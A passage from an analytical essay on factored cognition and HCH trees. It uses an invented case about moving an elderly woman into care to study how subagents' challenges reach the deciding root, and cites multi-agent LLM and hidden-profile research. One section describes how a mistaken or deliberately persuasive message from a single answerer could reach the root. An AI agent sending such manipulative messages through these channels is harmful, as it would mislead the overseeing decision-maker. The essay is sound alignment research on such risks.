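Short replies cause this loss, but they also make the method useful. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts about factored cognition, argues that a good subproblem is one with a short solution. A chess player can study a bishop move for an hour and then need to remember only that it loses. The short answer hides the details of that work and leaves room to think about the rest of the game. A root that reads "The care home is safer" gets the same benefit, but such a short reply also leaves out the neighbour.

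### Leaving the meeting early

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to factored cognition in a reply to Harth. He pictures a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines that run side by side, mostly doing nothing until a particular cue makes one interrupt. He compares this to a team meeting in which someone listens quietly, speaks up at once when a colleague proposes an idea the listener had tried without success last week, and then goes back to listening. In factored cognition, Byrnes says, that person would present a report and leave before they had something important to add.

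The answerer with Ana's accounts is in this position. Her monthly payments to the neighbour hardly seem worth mentioning in a reply about what each option costs. They become important when the root starts to write that Ana lives alone and that nobody would find her if she fell again, but by then the answerer has replied and is no longer available.

Harth answered that he had reached similar conclusions later in his series, but that Byrnes shouldn't dismiss the method, because a problem can still have a solution. Byrnes agreed that it might work but remained "cautiously pessimistic". Harth's reply doesn't name a solution, so its value depends on whether anyone can design a tree that lets an answerer speak again when the cue arrives. Ought's taxonomy contains three designs that might do this.

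### Follow-up messages

In strong HCH, the agents in the tree can hold conversations, whereas in weak HCH, the plain version, each copy of Hugh receives one question and returns one answer. People often use "HCH" for the weak version, although Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

In Ought's account of these conversations, creating an agent returns a pointer to it, for example @1. Sending a message to @1 returns a reply and a new pointer, @2, which refers to the agent after that exchange. The asker can send another message to @2 at any time, and the agent can still see the earlier exchange.

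With follow-up messages, the root can consult its answerers again. It drafts a verdict that includes the sentence "Ana lives alone and has no regular help", then sends the draft to all three and asks whether anything in their material conflicts with it. Prompted by that sentence, the answerer with the accounts can reply that Ana pays a neighbour every month, and the answerer with the medical record can add that this neighbour found her after both falls. With three extra messages, the root can put the two facts together.

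The method works only if the root thinks to circulate a draft that states its assumptions. A draft containing only "The care home is the better choice" would give the accounts answerer no more reason to mention the neighbour than the original question did. No follow-up question to these answerers would uncover the promise either, because none of them has page 9.

Messages can also go upward. Messages can contain pointers to agents, so the root could include a pointer to itself in each subquestion, and the answerer with the medical record could use it to ask, "Has anyone asked Ana?" In Ought's scheme, however, sending an agent a message doesn't alter that agent. It produces a reply and a new version of the agent that has read the message. The version of the root that will write the verdict is unchanged, so the answerer learns whether anyone has asked Ana but still has to put the concern into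 its own answer.

Some descriptions of strong HCH also include a shared memory that every agent can read and write. An answerer could reach the root directly by leaving a note there, and the root could read all the notes before giving its verdict. This fails if the root doesn't check the memory, or if agents leave more notes than it can read.

### Workspaces that stay open

A workspace normally closes once its answer has gone to the asker, so any errors in it stay uncorrected. Ought also considers a design it calls persistence, in which every workspace stays open. People receive a stream of small jobs, and in each one they improve a workspace slightly or pass if they see nothing to improve. When somebody changes an answer, the software sends the change to the asker's workspace and marks that workspace as "stale", meaning someone has to look at it again. If an asker rewords a subquestion,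 the workspace below also becomes stale.

Suppose a second person opens the medical workspace in Ana's case and adds to the answer that the same neighbour found her twice. This makes the root's workspace stale. Whoever opens it next notices the neighbour and adds a subquestion, "Does the neighbour help Ana regularly?" The subquestion opens a new workspace, whose answerer has a pointer to the accounts and finds the payments there. That answer makes the root's workspace stale again, and somebody revises the verdict.

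Persistence partly answers Byrnes's objection, because a late thought can still count even if the root doesn't ask for it. However, the second reader of the medical workspace sees the same slice as the first. They have another chance to notice something, but they get the cue only if somebody has changed the question in the meantime.

Ought also has an algorithm choose which workspace to open next, because each person sees only one workspace and so can't make the choice. Ought suggests that going through all the workspaces repeatedly might be enough in theory, but this takes a lot of work. Suppose the root and every asker split their question into three, and there are five levels below the root. The tree then has 243 answerers at the bottom and 364 workspaces in all. At fifteen minutes per workspace, going through them once takes 91 person-hours.

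The stale mark also shows only that an answer has changed, not whether the change matters. A corrected sum in the accounts would reopen the root's workspace just as the neighbour does. A change still moves up one level at a time, so if an asker reads the revised answer below and doesn't change their own, nothing above them becomes stale.

### Looking up the tree

The last of the three designs, reflection, is a "reflect" command that lets helpers inspect the tree, including the workspaces above the answerer's own. For example, an answerer unsure which unit of measurement would be most useful can have a helper check those workspaces instead of asking the asker. Ought proposes reflection because failures may go unnoticed when nobody sees the whole tree.

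In Ana's case, the answerer with the medical record gives the command and asks a helper what the root is trying to decide and whether it has asked anyone what Ana wants. The helper reports that the root is deciding whether to move her, and that its three subquestions concern safety, cost and the son's family. The answerer can now write "You are deciding whether to move Ana, and none of your subquestions asks what she wants", which is a much better challenge than "Make sure that somebody asks Ana". But reflection only informs the answerer, so the challenge still has to travel up to the root in a reply or by some other channel.

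Because a large tree is hard to inspect in small pieces, the system also faces what Ought calls a bootstrapping issue. Reflection could help the system fix whatever stops small pieces of thinking from adding up to a good answer, but the system may need that fix before it can reflect well.

This worry is more serious for some omissions than for others. A helper can check whether the root asked about Ana's wishes by reading only the root's workspace, whatever the size of the tree. The omission about the neighbour is harder to find, because the two facts could be in any two of the 364 workspaces, and a helper who doesn't yet know that the facts belong together has no reason to compare those workspaces.

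In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a related objection. He thinks an agent can be aligned only with respect to things it understands, so if a large group of agents understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions don't carry over to the group. He compares the group to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they want.

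An answerer who knows only that someone is asking how long Ana lay on the floor also can't object to moving her. Christiano replied that his argument for alignment doesn't infer an aligned whole from aligned parts. But an answerer can challenge a decision only if at least one person below the root knows that there is a decision, and reflection is one way to provide that knowledge.

### Four askers in a row

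A challenge usually has to pass through the askers above the answerer, whichever design the answerer used to form it. Suppose there are four askers between the answerer and the root, and each passes on 80% of the true challenges it receives and 30% of the false ones. If they judge independently, about 41% of true challenges (0.8⁴) and 0.8% of false ones (0.3⁴) reach the root.

At the flag rates assumed earlier, a single answerer raises 80 true challenges and 80 false ones in 1,000 cases. How many of each reach the root depends on the number of askers they pass through.

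| Askers in between | True challenges that arrive | False challenges that arrive | Share of arrivals that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct line) | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| One | 64 | 24 | 73% |
| Two | 51 | 7 | 88% |
| Three | 41 | 2 | 95% |
| Four | 33 | 1 | 98% |

A challenge that reaches the root through four askers is therefore almost certainly true, but more than half of the true challenges never reach it. Since the answerer noticed only 80 of the 200 omissions to begin with, the root learns of about 16% of the 200.

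A direct line delivers 47 more true challenges than the chain of four, and 79 more false ones. It is the better choice if the good done by acting on a true challenge is more than about 1.7 times the harm done by a false one. In Ana's case the ratio is probably far higher. The root can dismiss a false challenge about her wishes by checking its list of subquestions, while acting on a true one might stop her son from moving her against her will.

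The comparison changes when many answerers share the direct line. If each of the 243 answerers at the bottom of the larger tree raises a false alarm in 10% of sound cases, the root directly receives about 24 false alarms per sound case. If the alarms have to pass through four askers first, about one reaches the root for every five sound cases.

In the same tree, the chain mainly harms challenges that only one answerer can raise. It does little harm to challenges about expected considerations, because many answerers can raise them. If everyone at the bottom has a 40% chance of noticing that nobody asked about Ana's wishes, about 97 will notice, and around 40 of their challenges will reach the root. But if only one answerer can see the missing fact, that answerer has a 40% chance of noticing the omission and a 41% chance of getting the message through, so the challenge reaches the root 16%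 of the time.

Those challenges may also be harder to pass on. Any asker can see why Ana's wishes matter, but "The same neighbour found her twice" looks like a stray detail to an asker concerned with medical risk. If each of four askers passes on the obvious challenge 95% of the time and the odd one 50% of the time, 81% of the obvious challenges reach the root, but only 6% of the odd ones do.

The figures for the chain also depend on each asker judging independently. If the four askers were copies of one model that always reacted to a challenge in the same way, they would let through 80% of the true challenges and 30% of the false ones, the same as a single asker. More true challenges would reach the root, but the chain would lose most of its ability to filter out false ones.

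Adding a second reader at each level would help more. Suppose two people independently read every challenge that reaches an asker's workspace, which persistence would allow, and either of them can pass it on. Each level then lets through 96% of the true challenges and 51% of the false ones. After four levels, 85% and 7% remain, or about 68 true challenges and 5 false ones per 1,000 cases. The root gets most of the true challenges that a direct line would bring and few of the false ones, but every level needs twice as many readers.

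Alternatively, the rules could forbid askers to drop a challenge. Each asker would copy it upward word for word, in a separate field, and could add a short opinion on whether it is right. The software could merge duplicates, so that forty versions of "Has anyone asked Ana?" reached the root as one challenge with a count. The root would have more to read than with a filter, but a fact that only one answerer had noticed would still reach it.

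### What the faster routes cost

Challenges take time to travel through these channels. If each asker needs fifteen minutes to deal with a challenge, it takes an hour to pass through four of them, and a corrected question may take another hour to come back down. Copies of an AI model work much faster than people, but a root that waits for late challenges still has to decide when to stop.

Answerers also have more to read. With a limit of 400 characters per question, the five questions above an answerer at the bottom of the larger tree come to up to 2,000 characters, five times the limit for its own question. The extra reading seems worthwhile because it shows the answerer what the work is for. Showing every answerer the whole tree would require far more reading and defeat the purpose of the method, which was to give each answerer a small slice of the work.

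A more worrying drawback is that harmful messages also reach the root more easily. In the plain tree, an answerer with a mistaken or malicious message has to get it past every asker on the way up. With a direct line, any one of 243 answerers can send text straight to the root. Small slices were also supposed to make such messages easier to contain, but shared memory undoes this because every agent reads what any one agent writes. The chain offers less protection than the 0.8% figure suggests, though, because that figure is for ordinary false alarms. A message designed to persuade might get past each asker 90% of the time, and would then reach the root 66% of the time. On any of these routes, a short field that accepts only the name of a missing consideration would leave less room for persuasion.

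Answerers who can read one another's work may also start to agree too easily. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied discussions in which several AI agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. In the second round, when the agents had just seen the other answers, reasoning errors became less common but consensus errors more so. A tree could avoid some of this by letting answerers write their challenges before reading the other answers.

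### What happens when AI agents delegate

Studies of teams of AI agents suggest how these channels might perform in practice, although none tested a framing error in a moral question.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in seven popular multi-agent systems. Failing to ask for needed clarification accounted for 6.8% of the failures, withholding information for 0.85%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. These are shares of all the failures found, not of all runs, so they don't measure how often an agent with a reason to ask stays silent. Failing to ask seems to have been much more common than withholding useful information, though withholding may be undercounted because an annotator has to recognise that the unspoken fact mattered. The systems ran on models from about the time of GPT-4o.

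*AgentAsk* (2025) tries to supply the missing questions at the link between two agents, and uses demonstrations as part of teaching a system when to ask. This suits a misunderstanding between neighbours in the tree, but a question about a framing error has to travel past the neighbour to the root.

In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured how well information survives as it passes between agents in a team. They placed a unique marker, such as the name of a data source, at one point in the team and recorded how far the exact text travelled, as a percentage of the team's full depth. In other tasks, they gave one agent a false statement and counted how many later replies endorsed it or relied on it.

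| Model | Depth the marker reached | Later replies influenced by the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 80.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.6% | 40.3% |

These figures show that carrying true information and resisting false information are separate skills. Qwen was the best of the four models tested at the first, and GPT 4.1 mini at the second. The figures can't replace the 80% and 30% in the calculation, because they don't measure the chance that an asker passes a message on. A marker is also easier to preserve than a challenge, because an agent only has to copy it.

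The arrangement of the agents also accounted for 7–40% of the variation in how far markers travelled. Losses were greatest where several agents reported to one, which tended to drop a requirement that only one branch had mentioned. This didn't happen in simple chains. In an example from the paper, a configuration manager specifies a verified version of some software, a security auditor specifies a different version, and a deployment engineer combines their reports into a complete, valid plan that leaves out the verified version. Every asker in a tree merges several reports, so a fact like the neighbour is at risk of being dropped. The models were small or fairly old, and better ones may lose less.

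More recent models have problems of their own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the answerers in a tree, each agent had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. The closest match to Ana's case is a group of 224 legal tasks in which a lead agent had to write a document with help from up to four specialists who shared its goal.

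The lead could see a list of the specialists, but whether it contacted them depended mainly on the wording of the task. It usually wrote to them if the task specified which documents they held, and often ignored them otherwise. A root faces a similar problem, because if it has left something out, its instructions can't describe what is missing.

One of the legal tasks, a memo on market shares in an antitrust case, went wrong in two ways. In one run the lead contacted nobody and listed an expert's report as "not provided", although a specialist on its list had the report. In another run the lead did ask, waited four times, and filed the memo after hearing from only one specialist. The specialist with the expert's report finished too late and noted, "A2A delivery to Morgan [the lead] closed before the assessment went through." The memo still met 95% of the marking criteria, so the score barely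 reflected the absence of that specialist's work. Across the study, the share of runs in which the lead filed before every reply had arrived rose with team size.

In a third run of the same task, a specialist behaved much as an answerer in Ana's case should. Before answering, it warned the lead, "My workspace contains exactly ONE document", and listed five sources it didn't have. Other specialists answered from whatever the lead had told them without mentioning the gap. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the study to find which failures occur, and say it doesn't establish how often.

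No agent in any of their runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, which is their most troubling result for the four-asker calculation. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that it couldn't reach the web because one of its tools refused, and told the others so. The team never found the answer. Askers can stop 70% of false challenges only if they have some way to tell them from true ones, and these agents didn't look for one.

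Pitre and colleagues found that a wrong framing persisted through 60% of the failed discussions in their study and only 8% of the successful ones. Part of this difference is expected, because a group that corrects its framing is more likely to succeed. The results on a set of ethical judgements are more worrying, because a minority that began with the right answer changed the group's answer only about one time in sixteen. Such a minority failed in 28.75% of these discussions and succeeded in 1.88%. The agents debated as equals, so the figures don't show how a root would treat a lone answerer, but they suggest that a challenge could disappear before reaching the root if the answerers discussed it among themselves first.

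Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minorities more often. Putting the agents in a hierarchy made the group go back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce failures. Letting agents look things up cut the failure rate on two sets of factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. This is a reason to work on a tree's pointers to the file before adding answerers.

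### The channels in current tools

Developers have already built some of the channels that Ought described. OpenAI's guide to its multi-agent tool describes a root agent that creates subagents, which can create subagents of their own, and combines their work into a final answer. In the guide's sample task, three subagents review a software change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. This first split is much like the one in Ana's case and could leave something out in the same way.

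The tool gives both the root and the subagents six actions. One sends a message to an existing agent, and another gives an existing subagent more work, so an agent can rejoin the conversation after it has reported. A third lists every agent in the tree with the last task each received. An answerer with Ana's medical record could use this list to check whether any agent had the task of finding out what she wants. That check is most of what the answerer needs from reflection, and it doesn't require inspecting the whole tree.

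But a message waits in a queue and doesn't start a new turn for the recipient. The action that does start one works only on subagents, so a subagent can't make the root reconsider. If the root doesn't check its messages before writing the final answer, the challenge arrives too late, as the specialist's report did in the antitrust case.

None of the six actions is specifically for objecting to a task, and the guide's sample instructions for developers are about when to create subagents. In an article about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says that a model working as an agent should fill in underspecified details itself while taking care over real-world side effects. This is sensible for details such as the format of a report or the order of the work. But if an answerer treated Ana's consent as one more detail to fill in, it would send up a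 complete answer, and the root would have no sign that anything was missing. Developers who want challenges from below would have to ask for them in each subagent's instructions and tell the root to read its messages before it finishes.

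## Why an asker may ignore a correct challenge

Suppose the answerer with the medical record writes "Has anyone asked Ana what she wants?", and the root reads this before finishing the verdict. Nobody has asked her, so the challenge is correct, but it changes nothing unless the root acts on it.

### Dismiss it, add a question or start again

The root can dismiss the challenge and tell the son to move his mother, as planned. This takes almost no work and is the right response to a mistaken challenge, so a busy root may do it too often.

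The root can also keep its three answers and add one subquestion, "Does Ana understand the choice, and what does she want?" This fills the gap but may leave the verdict wrong. With the invented weights used earlier, the root still recommends the move if it adds Ana's refusal to the total without reconsidering how much her safety and her son's relief count. One extra subquestion is enough when the new consideration doesn't affect the others, as with a forgotten removal fee.

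The last option is to split the question in a new way. The root might now ask what Ana wants, what her son owes her, and what she would need to live safely at home. These questions change the comparison as well as adding to it, because answering them requires finding out what help Ana already gets, and that leads to the neighbour. The root can reuse the medical and financial answers, but it has to wait for the new ones.

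### How often a split can change

People constantly revise their questions as they think. Harth illustrates this by comparing a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. Both divide the problem into smaller questions and can choose each question in light of the answers so far. The person with a century can go through millions of questions, while the person with an hour has time for only a few but gets much better answers, since a whole tree works on each one.

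Harth considers this a serious handicap because good questions come from understanding the problem, and that understanding comes from answering earlier questions. In his rough model, each answer increases the asker's understanding by a fraction c, so t answers multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. For someone who learns only a thousandth as much from each question, the multiplier is (1 + c/1000)ᵗ.

If c is 0.5 and the person in the tree can ask ten questions, their understanding grows by a factor of about 58. The lone thinker needs about 8,100 questions to match this, but at ten seconds each, that takes less than a day of their century. Real progress is far less smooth, as Harth says, but the model shows why many poor rounds can be worth more than a few good ones.

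Christiano suggested that an asker could use one of its questions to ask which questions to ask. Harth replies that finding the best questions should be about as hard as solving the problem. Later in the work, the asker would also have to explain everything it had learned so far. He cites two early drafts for his series that answered the wrong questions, a mistake he discovered only by writing them. He thinks follow-up messages would supply missing context but would not solve the shortage of rounds.

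The value of a challenge therefore depends on when it arrives. Suppose the root can ask four subquestions, one after another. If the challenge about Ana's wishes comes with the first answer, the root has three questions left and can build a new split. If it comes with the third, the root can ask what Ana wants, but not also what her son owes her or what the neighbour does. If it comes with the fourth, the root has no questions left to investigate it. A sensible root would keep a question or two in reserve and begin with the subquestions most likely to show that the split is wrong.

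### Why the root left it out

A root with plenty of time may still dismiss a correct challenge. Its reaction depends on why it left the consideration out, and three causes are common.

The root may have overlooked Ana's wishes while thinking about falls and fees. It already believes her wishes matter, so a short reminder is enough.

Or the root may have considered her wishes and rejected them, for example because it took "mild dementia" to mean that she can't decide for herself. It would then see "Has anyone asked Ana?" as a false alarm. A useful challenge must address the root's reason, perhaps by quoting a doctor's note that Ana understood her last operation and agreed to it. The root can help by listing what it left out and why, since answerers can dispute a reason only if they know it.

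Finally, the root may not see a consideration as morally relevant at all. It could read page 9 itself and find only an old family arrangement about money. The philosopher Lawrence Blum, in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), calls the difference between those who see the moral features of a situation and those who miss them "one of the most important moral differences between people". He also discusses the moral judgment needed to apply a general rule to a particular situation. A root might believe that people should keep their promises, yet not recognise a conversation between a mother and her son as a promise.

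A reminder or an argument may not help this root, because "he promised" is the point it fails to appreciate. A comparison may work better. If a stranger had paid the son's debts in return for a right to stay in the house, the root would probably see that the son owed the stranger something. The comparison works only if the root recognises the obligation to the stranger.

Answerers usually can't tell which of these causes applies, so a challenge should include the fact and the reason as well as the missing consideration. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman expects a judge who reads "Don't do X" without the argument for it to do X anyway, and the root would probably ignore "Don't move Ana" too. "Page 9 says her son promised she could stay at home and took her money for it" is still under 100 characters and gives the root something to check.

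### What copies of the root can correct

In HCH the answerers are copies of the person at the root, which makes them good at correcting oversights. A copy who has the medical record may think of consent at once, even though the root forgot it while planning the whole case. Because they share values, the root will readily agree when the copy points it out.

Copies are less useful when the root has considered something and rejected it, because with the same facts they would probably reject it too. They help mainly when one of them has a fact the root lacked, such as the doctor's note.

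If the root can't see why a consideration matters, its copies probably can't either. None of them is likely to raise it, and if one mentions the promise in passing, the root is likely to overlook it. More copies don't help, because identical answerers add little to one another's judgment.

A defender of HCH could reply that it is supposed to capture one person's enlightened judgment. If that person would still give such a promise no weight after full reflection, a verdict that ignores it represents them accurately. This defence is reasonable when the blind spot would survive reflection, but people often notice what they have missed because somebody unlike them objects, and a tree of copies contains no such person. Christiano's condition that the person be "suitably prudent and wise" therefore matters a great deal.

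### When the challenge is morally mistaken

The root can't solve this problem by accepting every challenge, because then whoever objected most would decide the case. An answerer may be right that the split omits something but wrong that it matters. For example, one might write, "You haven't considered what people will say about a son who puts his mother in a home." The root did leave that out, and arguably it should have. Another might object that Ana is 84 and that her grandchildren would get more use out of the money.

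The root has to judge each challenge using the same judgment that may have caused the omission. A partial remedy is to make it investigate a challenge before rejecting it. Even a root that considers Ana's wishes irrelevant can use one subquestion to find out what they are, and her answer may persuade it when an argument would not. If it still rejects the challenge, it can record the reason beside the verdict, so that the son can disagree. Investigating each challenge is practical when there are only a few, but dozens would take too many rounds.

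### When only one member of a group knows something

Psychologists have long studied how groups treat information that only one member has. They usually use the hidden-profile task, in which the facts everyone knows favour one option but the full set of facts favours another.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read about all of A's faults but only two of his strengths. Each member read a different two, so the group collectively knew all eight.

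Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 groups with full information but in only 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information, although the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know different things. Discussion tended to strengthen people's initial preferences. In one version of the scattered condition, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups chose A despite the scattered information, and all seven started with at least two members who preferred him. This suggests that a lone answerer may struggle to persuade a root that already favours the care home.

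Later studies found the same difficulty. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden-profile task than when every member had all the information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same meta-analysis. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information the members pooled, and at 0.25 with how far the discussion focused on it.

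These results don't settle whether groups fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because members disregard them once they are mentioned. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information a group discussed affected the quality of its decision, which suggests that such facts influence the group once somebody mentions them.

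But people also judge new information by the preference they already have. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if their members exchanged all their information. Mojzisch and Schulz‐Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise found that groups sometimes failed without any faulty group process. When the process was at fault, the cause seemed to be that members pooled too little information overall, not that they favoured information they already had in common.

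Hearing other people's preferences also makes people less likely to find the best option. In an earlier experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants found the best option when they knew nothing about the other members' preferences, but only 28% did when they received invented preferences, even when one of those preferences was for the best option. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they began with preferences.

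A root should therefore collect challenges before it reads any recommendations or forms a view. If it circulates a draft to check its assumptions, the draft should leave out the recommendation to move her.

Two other findings suggest that an asker is less likely to accept an unusual challenge. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members may judge one another more competent for mentioning things that everyone knows. An answerer who repeats that falls are dangerous may therefore seem more competent than one who brings up an odd detail about a neighbour. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to a failure to correct for repetition. If all three answers mention Ana's falls, the root may give that fact too much weight.

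### How language models use what others report

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a language model's final answer depends on the answers to subquestions. The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. In one condition, the model split each question into subquestions, answered them in separate contexts, and combined the results. The researchers then inserted a mistake into one step and had the model redo the steps after it.

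The final answer changed in 33.6% of cases, compared with 9.6% when the model had reasoned in one continuous chain of thought. Splitting made the final answer depend more on the intermediate ones, but about two thirds of final answers stayed the same. That isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the altered steps may not have mattered. The experiment also differs from a challenge because it changed answers to questions the model had asked, while a challenge raises something the asker didn't ask about.

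In an informal observation from the same work, the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without more context, received no answer, and asked it again instead of correcting it. Similarly, an answerer who refused to recommend a move on the basis of a medical record might get the same question back.

Splitting a question gave some protection against a user's opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points with splitting and by 21.3 points with a chain of thought. The answerers didn't see the suggestion, but the model that combined their answers did. If Ana's son writes that he thinks a move would be best, the root can keep this from the answerers, but the root itself has still read his opinion.

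More recently, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose everything in the first round, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a milder instruction, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the current favourite might be wrong, and accuracy reached 73–80% in the three models tested. A root could give its answerers the same instruction with little effort.

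Longer discussions were less helpful. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. *Consilience* (2026) also warns that more agents or more rounds do not guarantee better reasoning. Harth's lone thinker benefits from a century only by using it to ask new questions, which agents don't do when they keep repeating what they all know.

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi et al., 2026) comes closest to testing a root. In its tasks, a separate model makes the decision from notes on a discussion it did not see. For example, a hospital has to choose a scanner supplier using twelve facts. Five support the best supplier, three favour a rival, and four are irrelevant. Each note begins with a tag that shows which of the four agents stated the fact.

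The researchers gave the deciding model all twelve facts. In the version most like a classic hidden profile, each supporting fact came from one agent and each misleading fact came from all four. Removing the tags made the decisions much more accurate.

| Deciding model | Correct with tags | Correct without tags |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 97.2% |

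The models apparently gave a fact more weight when more agents had stated it. The number of agents was not evidence of anything, because the researchers had decided which agents received each fact. When the supporting facts were widely held, the tags helped, and removing them lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points.

This is a reason to be cautious about merging duplicate challenges and showing the root how many answerers sent each one. If the root treats the count as a measure of importance, it will give too little weight to the neighbour, whom only one answerer may be able to mention. It would be better to show the root how many answerers could have noticed each point, or to show no count.

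Favouring rarely raised points doesn't solve the problem either. When the notes had room for only some of the facts, a rule that kept the rarest ones did no better on average than random selection (for Qwen, 64.0% correct against 64.5%). The rule worked well when the rare facts happened to support the right option and badly when they supported the rival.

Both research groups found that more information was lost before it reached a decision-maker than afterwards. In free discussions on HiddenBench tasks, Imel and colleagues found that DeepSeek agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. The deciding model did better with no notes than with the whole transcript. So a root's designers should probably work first on getting answerers to state their challenges, and then on how the root weighs them.

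But moral questions could be different. Everyone agrees that quick repairs count in a supplier's favour, so these tasks can test whether a model gives too little weight to a fact, but not whether it fails to see that a promise matters morally.

### Answerers with different moral outlooks

If copies share a blind spot, an obvious remedy is to fill the tree with people or models with different moral outlooks. Someone who thinks children owe their parents a great deal would be more likely to stop at page 9, and someone who values independence highly would ask what Ana wants before asking about her falls. People who hold a view can also explain it better than people who only know of it.

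The main argument against a mixed tree is that it may not represent anyone's considered judgment, which removes the original reason for trusting HCH. The root will also receive more challenges that it regards as mistaken, and may start to skim them. Mixing language models from different companies may not add much moral diversity either, because they may have learned much of their morality from the same texts.

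Research on disagreement in groups gives the idea some support. Nicholson and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that minority dissent improved both how groups exchanged information and what they decided. Assigned disagreement had mixed results. Members who were told to argue for different candidates brought out more unshared information but decided no better. In another experiment, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

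Results with language models vary even more. Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to be adversarial. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. An agent told to disagree may not notice anything new, so this is only indirect evidence about agents with different values.

A reasonable compromise is to use answerers with different outlooks, keep one trusted person or model at the root, and require the root to investigate challenges before rejecting them. The answerers would then raise more considerations and the root alone would still decide the case, though it could still fail to see why a consideration matters. Whoever chooses the outlooks can also leave something out, just as the first split can. A Kantian, a utilitarian and a virtue ethicist might all miss an obligation that Ana and her son take for granted because of their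 religion.

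## Checks that do not depend on the answerers

A root can also look for framing errors without waiting for answerers lower down to raise a challenge. It can ask how to split the question before splitting it, collect splits that several people make separately, have a critic read the whole file, or have two debaters argue over the verdict.

### Asking how to split the question

In its 2018 talk, Ought argued that factored cognition would need users to get help choosing how to split a problem. A user should first ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then ask for the result of applying that approach. The more of the budget the user gives to the first question, the more the approach can change.

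This works well for Ana's wishes. Someone with a whole workspace for the question "What approach should we take to deciding whether Ana should move?" would almost certainly reply that the root must find out what she wants and whether she can decide for herself.

The promise is different because, if the root sends only the sentence above, the answerer will recommend the same approach for Ana's file as for the file with the roof receipt on page 9. So this answerer needs the file too. A pointer to it is more useful here than it was for the medical question, because an answerer who has to say what the split should cover has a reason to open every page, including page 9, which the medical answerer had no reason to open.

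The answerer can't read a hundred pages in fifteen minutes, so they have to divide the reading. One method from the talk is to ask the same small question about every item in a list. A hundred people could each take one page and say whether it contains anything relevant to the move. At fifteen minutes a page, this takes 25 person-hours, and whoever gets page 9 would probably report the promise.

Nobody would report the payments to the neighbour, because they look unremarkable on their own page. Asking about every pair of pages would bring the two facts together, but 100 pages make 4,950 pairs, which would take more than 1,200 person-hours to check. Ought was willing to accept very laborious procedures in principle, because it hoped that machine learning would eventually imitate their results with much less work. A quicker method is to have each reader list the people and payments on their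 page and have one person compare the lists, but this works only if somebody thinks to list those things.

Ought also suggested going up another level and asking how to look for an approach. Someone answering that question can help without the file, for example by replying "Have somebody read every page before you choose the questions." General knowledge can lead to page 9 this way, but only because someone else reads the page.

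### Several splits made separately

Suppose three people each split the question without seeing the others' work, and each has a 30% chance of leaving out what Ana wants. All three will leave it out 2.7% of the time (0.3³) if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if a shared blind spot makes them leave it out in the same cases.

A partly shared blind spot is nearly as bad. Suppose nobody would think of Ana's wishes in 20% of cases, and in the other 80% each person independently misses them 12.5% of the time. Each person's overall miss rate is again 30%. Three splits then all miss her wishes in 20.2% of cases, and more splits cannot bring this below 20%.

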